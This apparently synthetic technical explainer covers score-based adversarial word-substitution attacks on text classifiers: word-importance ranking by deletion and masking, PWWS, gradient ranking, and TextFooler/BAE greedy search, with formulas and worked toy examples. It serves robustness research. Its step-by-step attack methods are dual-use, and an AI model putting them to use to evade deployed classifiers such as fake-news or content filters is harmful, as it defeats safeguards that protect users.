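# Word-importance ranking and population-based search in score-based attacks on language models

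## What the attacker can see, and why the search is hard

A score-based attack on a language model changes a few words of a text until the model changes its prediction, using only the confidence scores that the model returns. The model is usually a text classifier, which gives each text one label from a fixed list, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. A neural classifier computes a probability for each label and outputs the label with the highest probability. The probability of label y for text x is called its confidence score, written F_y(x). The classifier under attack is called the target model, and each text that the attacker submits to it is a query.

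*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) gives a typical case, in which a classifier labelled a film review complaining of "terrible acting, terrible plot, and terrible choice of actors" as negative with 78.0% confidence. The attack replaced the three uses of "terrible" with "horrific", "horrific" and "horrifying", "considered" with "regarded", and "kids" with "youngsters". The classifier then labelled the review positive with 59.8% confidence, although hardly anyone would read it as praise. Researchers call this an adversarial example, a text that people read as they read the original but that the model labels differently. Changing one word can be enough, as in an example from *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), where replacing "Perfect" with "Spotless" in "Perfect performance by the actor" moved a classifier from 99% positive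 to 100% negative.

Most of the methods date from 2018 to 2021 and were first tested on models that are small by present standards. The largest was often BERT, a Google model whose base version has 110 million parameters. Researchers still use the methods. *destroR* (2025), a study of attacks on Bangla-language models, describes two of them, TextFooler and BAE, as standard baselines. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) applies word and token swaps to search-engine components and to reward models, which score the answers of other language models.

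### From gradients to search

Adversarial examples first drew wide attention in image recognition. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, credits two groups, led by Christian Szegedy and Battista Biggio, with independently finding an effective way to construct them in 2013. Both groups used gradients. The gradient of a model's error with respect to an image gives, for each pixel, the direction in which a small change raises the error most. An attacker who shifts all the pixels slightly in those directions can change the model's label without visibly changing the picture.

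Words can't be changed by tiny amounts the way pixels can. No word lies one per cent of the way from "terrible" to "horrific", and a reader can see every replacement. Neural networks turn each word into a vector, a list of numbers called an embedding, and an attacker can compute gradients with respect to those vectors. Alzantot and colleagues rejected that approach because moving every word to a neighbour in the vector space ignores syntax and produces sentences that look odd. HotFlip, an attack from 2017, does use gradients to pick promising word swaps, but it requires access to the model's parameters. Alzantot and colleagues wanted an attack that worked without that access, so they searched through possible replacements, guided only by the confidence score.

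### Gradients, scores or labels only

What the attacker can see largely determines which methods the attacker can use. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters and can compute gradients. In a score-based attack, the attacker submits texts and receives the predicted label with its confidence scores, but has no access to parameters or gradients. In a label-only attack, the attacker receives only the label. NIST makes the same distinctions but calls label-only attacks "decision-based". Papers on text attacks, including *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025), often call score-based attacks "soft-label" and label-only attacks "hard-label".

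The scores matter because they measure partial progress. Suppose one replacement lowers the confidence in "negative" from 78% to 71%. The label has not changed, so a label-only attacker learns only that the attempt failed. A score-based attacker learns that the replacement helped and can build on it. The search methods depend almost entirely on this extra information.

It is less clear how often a real attacker gets scores. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) calls the label-only setting the most practical one because deployed applications typically return only a label. But developers now also use large language models as classifiers, and some of these can return scores. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* shows a model sorting news headlines into categories, with the probabilities of its output tokens converted into a confidence between 0 and 100%. However, OpenAI's API reference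 page, *Create chat completion*, warns that the available parameters differ between models, particularly for newer reasoning models, which generate intermediate steps before they answer. In a forum thread, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, users report that such models return no token probabilities. Other current systems return scores by design. *FlipJev* (2026) describes a commercial model that answers fixed questions about a text and gives a probability for every option. Whether a score-based attack is possible therefore depends on the interface as well as the model, and attacks on targets without usable scores need other methods.

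### The four parts of an attack

Morris and colleagues divide every attack on text into four parts, and later work, including the survey *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021), uses their scheme.

The goal function decides whether the attack has succeeded. An untargeted attack succeeds when the model gives any wrong label, and a targeted attack succeeds only when the model gives the label the attacker wants. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (2021) notes that untargeted attacks are generally easier. The transformation generates candidate changes, for instance by swapping a word for a synonym. The constraints are rules the changed text must satisfy, such as a minimum similarity to the original. The search method chooses which candidates to submit to the target model and which to keep.

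For an untargeted attack most searches try to maximise one quantity. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, write it as

score(x′) = 1 − F_y(x′),

where x′ is the changed text and y is the correct label of the original. The review by Alzantot and colleagues starts at 1 − 0.78 = 0.22. With two labels the prediction flips when the score passes 0.5, and maximising the score is the same as maximising the probability of the other label. With three or more labels the wrong answer needs only to overtake the rest. In one of Alzantot and colleagues' examples, replacing "runner" with "racer" moved a three-label classifier from 86% confidence in the right label to a wrong label at 43%, less than half but still the largest of the three.

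The formula assumes that y is still the correct label for x′, but the score does not test this. If a replacement turns a negative review into a positive one, the score rises just as it would for a real adversarial example, so the transformation and the constraints have to preserve the meaning.

### Where substitutes come from

A substitute is a word that the attack's rules allow in place of an original word. Four sources of substitutes recur.

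WordNet is a lexical database of English that lists synonyms. Its entries are handmade and fairly safe to use as substitutes, but it has no synonyms for many words, including proper nouns.

Counter-fitted word embeddings are word vectors adjusted so that synonyms lie close together. Ordinary embeddings place words near each other when they occur in similar contexts, so "good" ends up close to "bad", and swapping them in a sentiment task can reverse the correct label. An attack uses a word's nearest neighbours as substitutes. TextFooler, introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019), takes up to 50 neighbours with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way.

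HowNet is a knowledge base that describes more than 100,000 English and Chinese words with about 2,000 sememes, the smallest units of meaning. *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (Zang, Qi and colleagues, 2019) allows one word to replace another when a sense of one has the same sememes as a sense of the other.

Masked language models such as BERT learn to predict a hidden word from the words around it. An attacker can hide a word and use the model's predictions as substitutes. These fit the context well but can change the meaning. For example, both "good" and "bad" fit "the film was ___".

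The sources differ greatly in how many substitutes they provide. On three datasets, Zang and colleagues counted an average of 3.1 to 3.6 substitutes per word from WordNet, 3.3 to 3.4 from embeddings filtered by a language model, and 11.0 to 13.9 from HowNet. For "pie", in a sentence about a broken pie dish, WordNet gave none. The embeddings gave "tart" and "cake" but also "shoemaker". HowNet gave more than 60 words, including "cake", "pizza", "cheese" and "ham". Zang and colleagues count many of these as appropriate, but their standard is loose, since replacing "pie" with "ham" changes the meaning of the sentence even if it preserves the sentiment.

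Constraints then remove candidates. A part-of-speech check lets a noun replace only a noun. An embedding check requires the two words to have similar vectors. A sentence-encoder check, usually with Google's Universal Sentence Encoder, requires the vectors for the whole original text and the whole changed text to be similar. Many attacks also leave function words such as "the" unchanged and limit the share of words they change.

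The table describes six well-known attacks, mostly following the breakdown by Morris and colleagues. The constraints listed for SememePSO, an attack by Zang and colleagues, come from their own paper. PWWS is a 2019 attack by Shuhuai Ren and colleagues, and BAE and BERT-Attack both date from 2020. In their usual form, all six attacks are untargeted, and none replaces stop words, the most common function words.

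| Attack | Source of substitutes | Main constraints | Search method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzantot's genetic attack | Counter-fitted embeddings | Embedding distance, language-model fit, share of words changed | Genetic algorithm |
| PWWS | WordNet | None further listed | Greedy, in ranked order |
| TextFooler | Counter-fitted embeddings | Embedding distance, part of speech, sentence-encoder similarity | Greedy, in ranked order |
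| SememePSO | HowNet | Part of speech, share of words changed | Particle swarm optimisation |
| BAE | BERT's predictions | Sentence-encoder similarity | Greedy, in ranked order |
| BERT-Attack | BERT's predictions | Sentence-encoder similarity, number of words changed | Greedy, in ranked order |

Adjacent rows often differ in several columns. When an attack uses both a new search method and a new source of substitutes, either may explain its higher success rate.

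### The size of the search space

The search space is the set of all texts that an attacker can build from the allowed substitutes and that satisfy the constraints. Before the constraints remove anything, its size follows from a short count. If a text has W words and each has T substitutes, every position has T + 1 options, the original word included. The choices multiply, which gives (T + 1)^W texts, and one of them is the unchanged original. That leaves

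(T + 1)^W − 1

changed texts. For a sentence of 20 words with 5 substitutes each, the number is 6^20 − 1, or about 3.66 × 10^15. At a thousand queries a second, submitting them all would take some 116,000 years. A review of 152 words, the average length in one common dataset, would have more than 10^118 variants.

Capping the number of changes still leaves a large search space. Zang and colleagues discard any text in which more than 25% of the words have changed, which limits the 20-word sentence to five changes but leaves about 52 million variants. The source of substitutes matters even more because it determines T, which is in the base of the power. For a 17-word sentence, going from 3 substitutes per word to 11 multiplies the space by 3^17, or about 129 million.

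The large number of possible combinations makes the search hard only because the effect of a word on a neural classifier's score depends on its context. Two replacements that each do little may flip the label together, while combining two that each shift the score a lot may work no better than using one of them. If each replacement shifted the score by a fixed amount regardless of the other words, the attacker could test the 100 single replacements in the 20-word sentence and take the best one at each position.

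So attackers use heuristics, which examine a tiny part of the space and use the scores to decide where to search next. Heuristics can miss adversarial examples that exist, so a failed attack shows that one search found nothing within its budget, but is much weaker evidence that there was nothing to find. A larger space is harder to search, but it can also help the attacker. Yoo and colleagues point out that looser constraints admit more candidates, which makes it more likely that some text that fools the model exists and that the search finds it.

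### Datasets and measures

Most experiments use the same few English datasets. The lengths below are averages from Jin and colleagues, except the SST-2 figure, which is from Zang and colleagues.

| Dataset | Texts | Labels | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Whole film reviews | Positive, negative | 215 |
| Yelp | Customer reviews | Positive, negative | 152 |
| AG News | News titles with descriptions | World, sports, business, science and technology | 43 |
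| MR | Sentence-length film reviews | Positive, negative | 20 |
| SST-2 | Sentence-length film reviews | Positive, negative | 17 |
| SNLI | Pairs of short sentences | Entailment, contradiction, neutral | 8 |

SNLI tests whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. Attackers usually change only the hypothesis, so they have eight or nine words to work with. Long texts give them far more words to change, which is why success rates tend to be highest on IMDB. But Alzantot and colleagues limited IMDB reviews to 100 words, and Zang and colleagues used only texts of 10 to 100 words, so their IMDB results are weak evidence about full-length reviews.

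Four measures describe the outcome. The attack success rate is the share of attacked texts for which the attack finds a change that alters the model's prediction. The choice of denominator matters because a text that the model already gets wrong requires no attack. *Antares-Smaug* (2026), a study of attacks on models that choose among options, counts only the items that the model answers correctly before any change. Alzantot and colleagues likewise attacked only correctly classified texts, as did Zang and colleagues.

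After-attack accuracy is the share of all test texts that the model still labels correctly after the attack. If the attacker skips texts the model already misclassifies, after-attack accuracy equals the original accuracy multiplied by one minus the success rate. Jin and colleagues report that TextFooler lowered BERT's accuracy on MR from 86.0% to 11.5%, a success rate of about 87%.

The modification rate is the share of a text's words that the attack has changed. In the same experiments it was 16.7% on MR and 6.1% on IMDB, but IMDB reviews are longer, so the attack changed about 13 words in an average review and 3 in an average MR sentence. Alzantot and colleagues capped the rate at 20% for reviews and counted any attack that exceeded the cap as a failure. They note that a higher cap would have raised the success rate and lowered the quality of the texts.

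Researchers use the number of queries an attack makes as a stand-in for its running time. For an outside attacker, more queries also mean more expense and a higher risk of detection. TextFooler needed 166 queries per text on MR and 1,134 on IMDB. Averages are not always comparable across studies. For example, Yoo and colleagues average only over successfully attacked texts, which leaves out the queries used in failed attacks. Some studies set a query limit instead. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* allows its attack 200 queries per text when it generates training examples and 2,000 when it evaluates a finished model, so success rates under the two limits are not directly comparable.

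## Scoring a word by the confidence lost without it

Most words in a text have little effect on the label a classifier gives it, so an attacker who can find the few that matter has a much smaller search. The usual method is to remove each word in turn and rank the words by how far the confidence score falls. For a text of n words, this word-importance ranking takes n + 1 queries, one for the original text and one for each version with a word missing.

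### Deleting one word at a time

For a text x with correct label y, the deletion score of the i-th word, w_i, is

I(w_i) = F_y(x) − F_y(x without w_i).

Suppose a toy logistic classifier gives each word a fixed weight, adds up the weights and a constant called the bias, and converts the total z into a probability, 1/(1 + e^−z). For the label "negative", the weights are 1.0 for "dull", 0.8 for "tedious", 1.5 for "awful" and 0 for all other words, and the bias is −1.4. The review "A dull, tedious film with awful pacing" has a total of 1.9, so the probability of "negative" is 0.870. Without "awful", the total is 0.4 and the probability is 0.599, so "awful" scores 0.271. "Dull" scores 0.159, "tedious" scores 0.120, and the other four words score 0. An attacker who followed this ranking would start with "awful".

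TextFooler, the attack by Jin and colleagues, uses this score with an extra term for words whose deletion already changes the label. If the shortened text gets a new label y′, TextFooler adds the rise in confidence for y′:

I(w_i) = [F_y(x) − F_y(x without w_i)] + [F_y′(x without w_i) − F_y′(x)].

With two labels, the extra term doubles the score, because one label gains whatever the other loses. This can't change the ranking, because a deletion that flips the label pushes F_y below 0.5, so it already scored higher than any deletion that leaves the label unchanged.

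With three labels, the extra term can change how the words rank. Suppose a classifier gives labels A, B and C probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, and A is correct. Deleting one word changes them to 0.42, 0.29 and 0.29. A is still the most probable label, so the word scores 0.38. Deleting a different word gives 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05. A has lost only 0.35, but the predicted label is now B, so the extra term applies and raises the word's score to 0.70.

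Jin and colleagues rank the words so that they can change as few as possible, which helps preserve the meaning. TextFooler drops stop words from the list only after the ranking, when it has already queried the model once for each of them.

### Origins in erasure

The idea comes from work on explaining neural networks. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, erased parts of what a model works with and measured the effect on its predictions. They erased single dimensions of word vectors, units inside the network, and whole words. For words, they started from S(x) = −log F_y(x), which grows as the model becomes less confident in the correct label, and computed its relative change:

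[S(x without w_i) − S(x)] / S(x).

The paper prints the formula with the opposite sign, but the version above matches the scores it reports. In the toy example, "awful" gets 2.68, "dull" 1.45 and "tedious" 1.06. Within a single text, this formula always ranks words in the same order as the deletion score, because both scores rise as F_y(x without w_i) falls. But when the model is almost certain, S(x) is close to zero, and dividing by it produces very large numbers. A fall in confidence from 99.9% to 90% gives a deletion score of 0.099, but this formula gives about 104, which is also the score of "masterpiece" in one of Li and colleagues' models.

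Some words had negative scores, meaning the model did better without them. In "skip work to see it at the first opportunity", a positive comment on a film, "skip" scored −0.83. An attacker would leave such a word in place because it already pushes the model towards the wrong label.

Li and colleagues also looked for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the label. Trying every combination is not feasible for long texts, so they trained a second model by reinforcement learning to choose the words, with a reward of 1/|D| for removing a set D that changed the label. They noted that this was close to generating adversarial examples, but they wanted to learn what the classifier relied on, and a review missing its key words would not pass for the original. Later attacks still scored words by removing them one at a time, but used the scores to decide which words to replace with substitutes.

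### Masking, and scoring by beginnings and endings

Instead of deleting a word, an attacker can cover it up. DeepWordBug, an attack that Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, replaces each word in turn with the unknown token, the symbol that word-based models use for anything outside their dictionary. Its "Replace-1" score is

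F_y(x) − F_y(x with w_i replaced by the unknown token).

If the unknown token has weight 0 in the toy classifier, masking and deletion give identical scores. In a neural network the scores can differ, because deletion also shortens the text and brings the neighbouring words together.

Masking suits DeepWordBug well because the attack works by misspelling words. "Taem" is not in the dictionary, so a word-based model maps it to the unknown token, and the Replace-1 score of "Team" is exactly the loss of confidence that the misspelling will cause. For an attack that swaps in synonyms, the score is only a proxy because it measures the effect of removing the old word but not the effect of adding the new one.

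TextAttack, the attack library by Morris and colleagues, offers both versions. A comment in its code describes the masking version as TextFooler's method, although Jin and colleagues delete the word in their paper. Masking is less natural on many current language models, which split unfamiliar words into smaller known pieces and so rarely need an unknown token. On those models, an attacker has to delete the word or replace it with neutral filler.

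DeepWordBug has three further scores, built from the text before and after the word. Gao and colleagues designed them for recurrent networks, which read a text one word after another. The head score is the change in confidence when the word joins the text before it:

Head(w_i) = F_y(w_1 … w_i) − F_y(w_1 … w_{i−1}).

The tail score does the same with the text after it:

Tail(w_i) = F_y(w_i … w_n) − F_y(w_{i+1} … w_n).

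The combined score is Head + λ · Tail, where the attacker sets λ. With λ = 1, the scores in the toy review are 0.598 for "awful", 0.383 for "tedious" and 0.362 for "dull". "Tedious" now ranks above "dull" despite its lower weight, purely because of their positions in the review. Each word is added to a fragment with a different total, and a given weight changes the probability most when the total is near zero.

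Gao and colleagues tested the scores on eight datasets, allowing at most 30 character edits per text. Against a word-level recurrent network, the attack removed on average 68% of the original accuracy with the tail score, 64% with the combined score, 63% with Replace-1 and 44% with the head score. Against a character-level convolutional network, it removed 49% with Replace-1, 32% with the tail score, 30% with the combined score and 11% with the head score. Neither a convolutional network nor BERT processes a text from one end to the other, so the original reason for splitting the text into beginnings and endings does not apply to them.

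### Weighting importance by the best substitute

A word can matter a lot to the classifier and still be a poor target if every allowed substitute has nearly the same effect as the original. Probability-weighted word saliency (PWWS) tries to correct for this. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019) compute it in three steps.

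First, they mask each word with the unknown token and record the drop in confidence, which they call the word's saliency, S_i. Then they try all the substitutes for each word and keep the one that lowers the confidence most, w_i*. Its gain is

ΔP_i = F_y(x) − F_y(x with w_i replaced by w_i*).

Finally, they turn the saliencies into weights with a softmax, a function that converts any list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1, and multiply each weight by the gain:

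H_i = [e^(S_i) / Σ_k e^(S_k)] · ΔP_i.

The sum runs over all the words in the text. PWWS then replaces words in descending order of H_i. The substitutes come from WordNet. The attack may also replace a name, such as a place name, with another of the same type from texts with other labels.

In the toy review, suppose the attack can replace "awful" with "lousy" (weight 1.1) or "dreadful" (1.4), "dull" with "slow" (0.1) or "drab" (0.7), and "tedious" with "lengthy" (−0.3) or "wearisome" (0.6).

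| Word | Deletion or masking score | Best substitute | Gain | Softmax weight | PWWS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| awful | 0.271 | lousy | 0.052 | 0.172 | 0.009 |
| dull | 0.159 | slow | 0.139 | 0.154 | 0.021 |
| tedious | 0.120 | lengthy | 0.180 | 0.148 | 0.027 |

PWWS reverses the order. "Awful" is the most important word, but its substitutes are almost as negative. "Tedious" is the least important of the three and the easiest to exploit. Replacing it with "lengthy" lowers the confidence more than deleting it, because "lengthy" counts slightly in favour of "positive". An attacker who follows the deletion ranking has to replace all three words to change the label, whereas in PWWS order two replacements are enough, bringing the probability of "negative" down to 0.475.

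The softmax weights in the table are similar because saliencies are differences between probabilities, which limits how far apart they can be. If the saliencies all lie between 0 and 1, the largest weight can be at most e (about 2.7) times the smallest, and in the toy review it is only 1.3 times the smallest. The ratio between gains has no such limit, and here the gains vary by a factor of 3.4. Despite its name, PWWS therefore ranks words mostly by the gain from their best substitutes, with a small correction for importance.

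Ren and colleagues' own results fit this reading. They compared PWWS with an attack that orders words by saliency alone and one that works from left to right, on six combinations of dataset and convolutional or recurrent network. Ordering by saliency alone left the classifier with lower accuracy than left-to-right order in three cases, higher accuracy in two, and the same accuracy in one. PWWS did better than both in all six, so in these experiments knowing which words had good substitutes helped much more than saliency did. On film reviews with a convolutional network, for example, the saliency order changed 14.4% of the words and left an accuracy of 9.6%, while PWWS changed 3.8% and left 5.5%.

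Obtaining that knowledge takes many queries. For a sentence of 20 words with 5 substitutes each, a deletion ranking takes 21 queries, while PWWS takes 121 because it must submit every single-word replacement before making its first change.

TextAttack's implementation also departs slightly from the formula. It multiplies the softmax weight by the changed text's score, 1 − F_y, whereas Ren and colleagues multiply it by the gain. The score equals the gain plus a constant that is the same for every word. The constant is larger when the classifier was less sure of the original text, so differences between substitutes then count for less. The change doesn't affect the ranking in the toy example, but it could in other texts.

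### Words that matter only together

Removing words one at a time can't measure their joint effect. Suppose a classifier gives "negative" a probability of 0.95 if a review contains "dull" or "tedious" or both, and 0.30 if it contains neither. In a review with both words, deleting either one leaves the probability unchanged, so each scores 0, but deleting both lowers it by 0.65. A long review that repeats a complaint may contain many such words.

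Even in the logistic classifier, whose weights do not interact, the effect of deleting several words together is not the sum of their separate effects. Deleting "awful" and "dull" together lowers the probability by 0.516, while their separate scores add up to 0.430. This happens because the classifier adds the weights before converting the total into a probability, and the logistic curve is flatter near certainty than in the middle.

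How much this matters in practice depends on the task. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, compared ways of finding the set of tokens (words or pieces of words) whose removal most lowers a BERT classifier's confidence. LIME, a common explanation method, scores each token by fitting a linear model to the classifier's outputs on many partial versions of the text. The paper's own method, parallel local search, tests whole sets of tokens and repeatedly improves them. Each method had the same computing budget, typically 1,000 passes through the model. On yes-or-no questions about a passage, removing LIME's highest-ranked tokens lowered confidence by 52 points on average, compared with 73 for the sets found by the search. The figures were 82 and 88 on SNLI, and both methods reached 40 on a third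 dataset, MultiRC. LIME is not a deletion score, but it also assumes that each token has its own importance, and that assumption made the drop in confidence smaller by between zero and about 20 points.

Importance also changes as the text changes. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly removed the least important word from questions and recomputed the scores. In a question about which company won a free advertisement, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important in one step, after they removed a single word that had seemed unimportant. An attack that ranks the words only once, on the original text, may therefore have an outdated ranking after its first replacement. Ranking the words again takes about n more queries each time.

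### Texts with a hole in them

A sentence with a word missing is unlike most of what the classifier saw in training, and neural networks can behave oddly on unfamiliar input. Feng and colleagues demonstrated this by removing words for as long as the prediction stayed the same. A reading-comprehension model answered "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" correctly with 78% confidence. When only the word "did" remained, it gave the same answer with 91% confidence. On average, the reading questions shrank to 2.3 words and SNLI hypotheses to 1.5. People's score on the reading questions fell from 81 to 32 when they saw only the shortened versions.

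Feng and colleagues blame the models' overconfidence more than the scoring method. When they trained the models further to be unsure about such fragments, the reading questions shrank only to 5.0 words, and the models lost no accuracy. The scores' disagreement with human judgement hardly matters to an attacker, who wants to know which words the model responds to. In one example, the model did not respond to "Broncos", which scored as the least important word in a question about where the Broncos practised, although nobody could answer the question without it.

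Hase and colleagues go further, objecting that a model has learned nothing about gaps from its training data, so its response to one depends partly on accidents such as the random numbers that training started from. The clearest case is a BERT model trained to classify single words. Masking the only word leaves only the mask token, a placeholder that never appeared in the task's training data, so every word's importance depends on the model's output for a symbol it was never trained to classify.

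To measure the effect, they removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random from SNLI and SST-2 texts and recorded how much accuracy BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model, retained. A removal method that preserved more accuracy presumably produced less alien texts. Replacing the tokens with the mask token, or making the network ignore their positions, worked best. On SST-2, deleting the tokens outright left RoBERTa up to 4.7 points less accurate than the best method did, and filling their places with zeros left BERT up to 10.5 points less accurate. Only someone with inside access can make the network ignore positions, so the mask token is the better option for an outsider, provided the interface accepts it.

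Hase and colleagues then trained BERT on both whole texts and texts with random gaps. This raised accuracy on the reduced texts by up to 22.9 points and almost erased the differences between the ways of removing tokens. It also changed how important words appeared to be. On the yes-or-no questions, removing the best token sets found by random search lowered the ordinary model's confidence by 56 points, but the retrained model's by only 32. Part of the ordinary model's loss probably came from the gaps themselves rather than the missing information.

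The accuracy tests removed at least a fifth of each text, and the confidence figures are averages over removals of 5% to 50%, whereas a deletion score is based on removing one word. Removing one word is a small change to a 215-word film review but takes away an eighth of an eight-word SNLI hypothesis, so the objection is stronger for short texts. Hase and colleagues also concede that, for a single trained model, the change in the words is undoubtedly what caused a drop in confidence. But attackers need the drop to predict the effect of replacing the word, and any part of it caused by the gap will not recur when a substitute fills that gap.

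### Removal scores on large language models

Researchers still use the method on much larger models, mostly to explain their outputs. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) compares against it under the name "occlusion", where the score can be the log-probability of a generated token instead of a label's probability. The paper notes that deleting tokens can produce unfamiliar input, so many implementations insert a neutral token instead. It also describes ReAGent, which fills the gap with plausible alternatives. This is closer to how a substitution attack changes the text.

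*Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) applies the idea to a whole response. The model first answers the full prompt. The researchers then remove one word from the prompt, keep the response fixed, and compute how probable the response now is. If L is the average log-probability per token of that response, the influence of the k-th prompt word is

Δ_k = |L(prompt without word k) − L(full prompt)|.

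The score uses an absolute value so that a word counts as influential whether removing it makes the response less or more likely. An attacker would have to restore the sign, since removing a word like "skip" in Li and colleagues' example moves the prediction in the wrong direction. The attacker would also need the probability of a response that the model is not currently generating, which many interfaces do not provide.

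Close scores are another source of error. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) tested importance scores on versions of Llama and Mistral, partly by removing or inserting words in ranked order. The paper attributes its method's weaker results on some of these tests to the many words with similar scores, whose order a little noise can change. The finding concerns a different way of scoring, but an attack that follows a ranking also depends on the order. In the toy review, the scores for "dull" and "tedious" differ by only 0.039.

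### Ranking by gradient

With inside access, an attacker can estimate all the deletion scores at once. Feng and colleagues take the gradient of the confidence score with respect to each word's vector e_i and multiply it by the vector itself:

I(w_i) ≈ e_i · ∂F_y/∂e_i.

This approximation extends the slope at the original text in a straight line to the point where the word's vector is zero. It needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, however long the text is. In their experiments it picked the same words for removal as actual deletion did. In the toy classifier, the corresponding estimate is the word's weight times 0.870 × 0.130, which gives 0.170 for "awful", 0.113 for "dull" and 0.091 for "tedious". The order is right, but the values are too low because the curve is flatter at 0.870 than at lower confidence.

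Attack results don't support Jin and colleagues' claim that choosing important words is trivial for anyone who can inspect gradients. In Gao and colleagues' tests, gradient ranking removed on average 16% of the recurrent network's accuracy and 22% of the convolutional network's, compared with 63% and 49% for Replace-1. One entry behind the 16% is inconsistent with the accuracy printed beside it, but correcting it would raise the average only to about 21%. The comparison also favours Replace-1, which measures the effect of the same edit that DeepWordBug makes to a word-based model's input.

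Yoo and colleagues made a fairer comparison by giving every ranking the same substitutes and constraints. In 12 of 15 settings, deletion and masking did at least as well as gradient ranking. When they attacked BERT on SNLI with substitutes from HowNet, masking succeeded on 85% of texts and gradient ranking on 68%.

Part of the reason may be that Yoo and colleagues rank words by the norm, or length, of the gradient without multiplying it by the word's vector. In a classifier that adds up the word vectors and applies one set of weights to the sum, the gradient is the same at every position, so its length cannot rank the words. Real networks are more complicated, but the length still measures how sensitive the model is to changes at a position rather than how much the word there contributes.

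Gradients do save queries. On Yelp reviews with substitutes from counter-fitted embeddings, masking and gradient ranking both succeeded against BERT on 33.2% of texts, but masking needed 187 queries per successful attack, compared with 55 for gradient ranking.

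## Greedy search: in ranked order, over all positions, and with a beam

An attacker can use a word-importance ranking to decide where to start, but still has to choose the replacements. The simplest method is greedy search, which makes the best single change available at each step and never reverses it. Greedy searches differ mainly in how many options they compare before each step. The version that compares the fewest looks at one word at a time, in ranked order. Others compare more, either by considering changes at every position or by carrying several partly changed texts forward at once.

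### TextFooler step by step

TextFooler, the 2019 attack by Jin and colleagues, is the best-known search in ranked order. It works as follows.

1. It ranks the words by their deletion scores.
2. It drops stop words from the sorted list.
3. For the first word on the list, it collects up to 50 close neighbours from the counter-fitted embeddings.
4. It discards neighbours with a different part of speech, and those that change the sentence too much according to the Universal Sentence Encoder.
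5. It puts each remaining candidate into the text and queries the target model.
6. If any candidate changes the label, the attack ends, and TextFooler picks the one whose text is most similar to the original. If none does, it keeps the candidate that leaves the lowest confidence in the correct label, provided this is lower than before, and goes back to step 3 with the next word.

If the list runs out before the label changes, the attack fails. Steps 3 and 4 use no queries, because the attacker can use the embeddings, the part-of-speech tagger and the sentence encoder without the target model.

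The toy classifier labels "A dull, tedious film with awful pacing" negative with a probability of 0.870. The deletion ranking puts "awful" first. Its two substitutes, "lousy" and "dreadful", lower the probability to 0.818 and 0.858, so the attack keeps "lousy". The next word is "dull", and the attack keeps "slow", which gives 0.646, over "drab", which gives 0.769. For "tedious", "lengthy" lowers the probability to 0.378 and flips the label, while "wearisome" would leave it at 0.599. The final sentence is "A slow, lengthy film with lousy pacing". The attack used 14 queries, 8 for the ranking and 6 for the substitutes.

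Jin and colleagues write that TextFooler's sentence check compares the changed text with the original. In their pseudocode, however, TextFooler compares the changed text with the version just before the latest replacement, and uses the original only to choose among successful candidates. The pseudocode's rule is looser because a text can move far from the original in small steps that each pass the check.

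### What TextFooler achieved

The results drew attention because BERT was then new and had seemed fairly robust. TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy on IMDB from 90.9% to 13.6%, and its accuracy on MR to 11.5%. Older networks did worse. A convolutional network's accuracy on IMDB fell from 89.2% to 0.0% with 3.5% of the words changed.

The hardest dataset to attack was a set of real and fake news articles averaging 885 words. BERT's accuracy there was still 19.3% after 4,403 queries per article. Jin and colleagues found it easy to alter a real article so that the model classified it as fake, and much harder to do the reverse.

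TextFooler used about 216 of its 1,134 queries for an average IMDB review to rank the words and about 918 to try substitutes. That is about 70 substitute queries for each of the roughly 13 words it changed, although it tries at most 50 candidates per word. It probably used the extra queries on words for which no candidate lowered the confidence.

Jin and colleagues also ran the attack without the sentence-similarity check. BERT's accuracy on MR fell to 6.2%, compared with 11.5% with the check, and the average number of queries dropped from 166 to 131. The attack had more candidates to try for each word, but it used fewer queries because some of those candidates were stronger and it could stop after replacing fewer words. The replacements fit their sentences less well, however. In "their computer animated faces are very expressive", TextFooler replaced "expressive" with "affective" when it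 used the check and with "diction" when it didn't.

Even with the check, some replacements were wrong. In "One man shows the ransom money to the other", TextFooler replaced "shows" with "testify", which is close to "show" only in the sense of proving something. In "A man with headphones is biking", it replaced "biking" with "motorcycle". Errors like these are hard to avoid when a word has the same list of neighbours in every sentence.

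### Substitutes from a masked language model

BAE and BERT-Attack kept the ranked search and took their substitutes from BERT. In BAE, by Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020), the attacker hides the word and uses BERT to fill the gap. Their example is "The restaurant service was poor", where a list of synonyms might include "broke" for "poor" and BERT would produce something like "terrible".

BAE ranks the words by deletion, as TextFooler does. At each position it takes BERT's 50 most probable fillers and removes those with a different part of speech or a sentence similarity below 0.8. It then chooses among the rest by TextFooler's rule. BERT reads the text with all earlier replacements in place, so its suggestions fit the current sentence. But only the similarity check stops BAE from replacing "good" with "bad", which would fit just as well.

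Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, used BERT to suggest replacements without masking the original word. They argue that if "cat" is masked in "I like the cat", "dog" fits equally well, but if BERT is given the whole sentence, its predictions stay closer to "cat". Leaving the word in place also saves computation, because one pass over the original text gives suggestions for every position. However, these suggestions do not account for replacements the attack has since made nearby.

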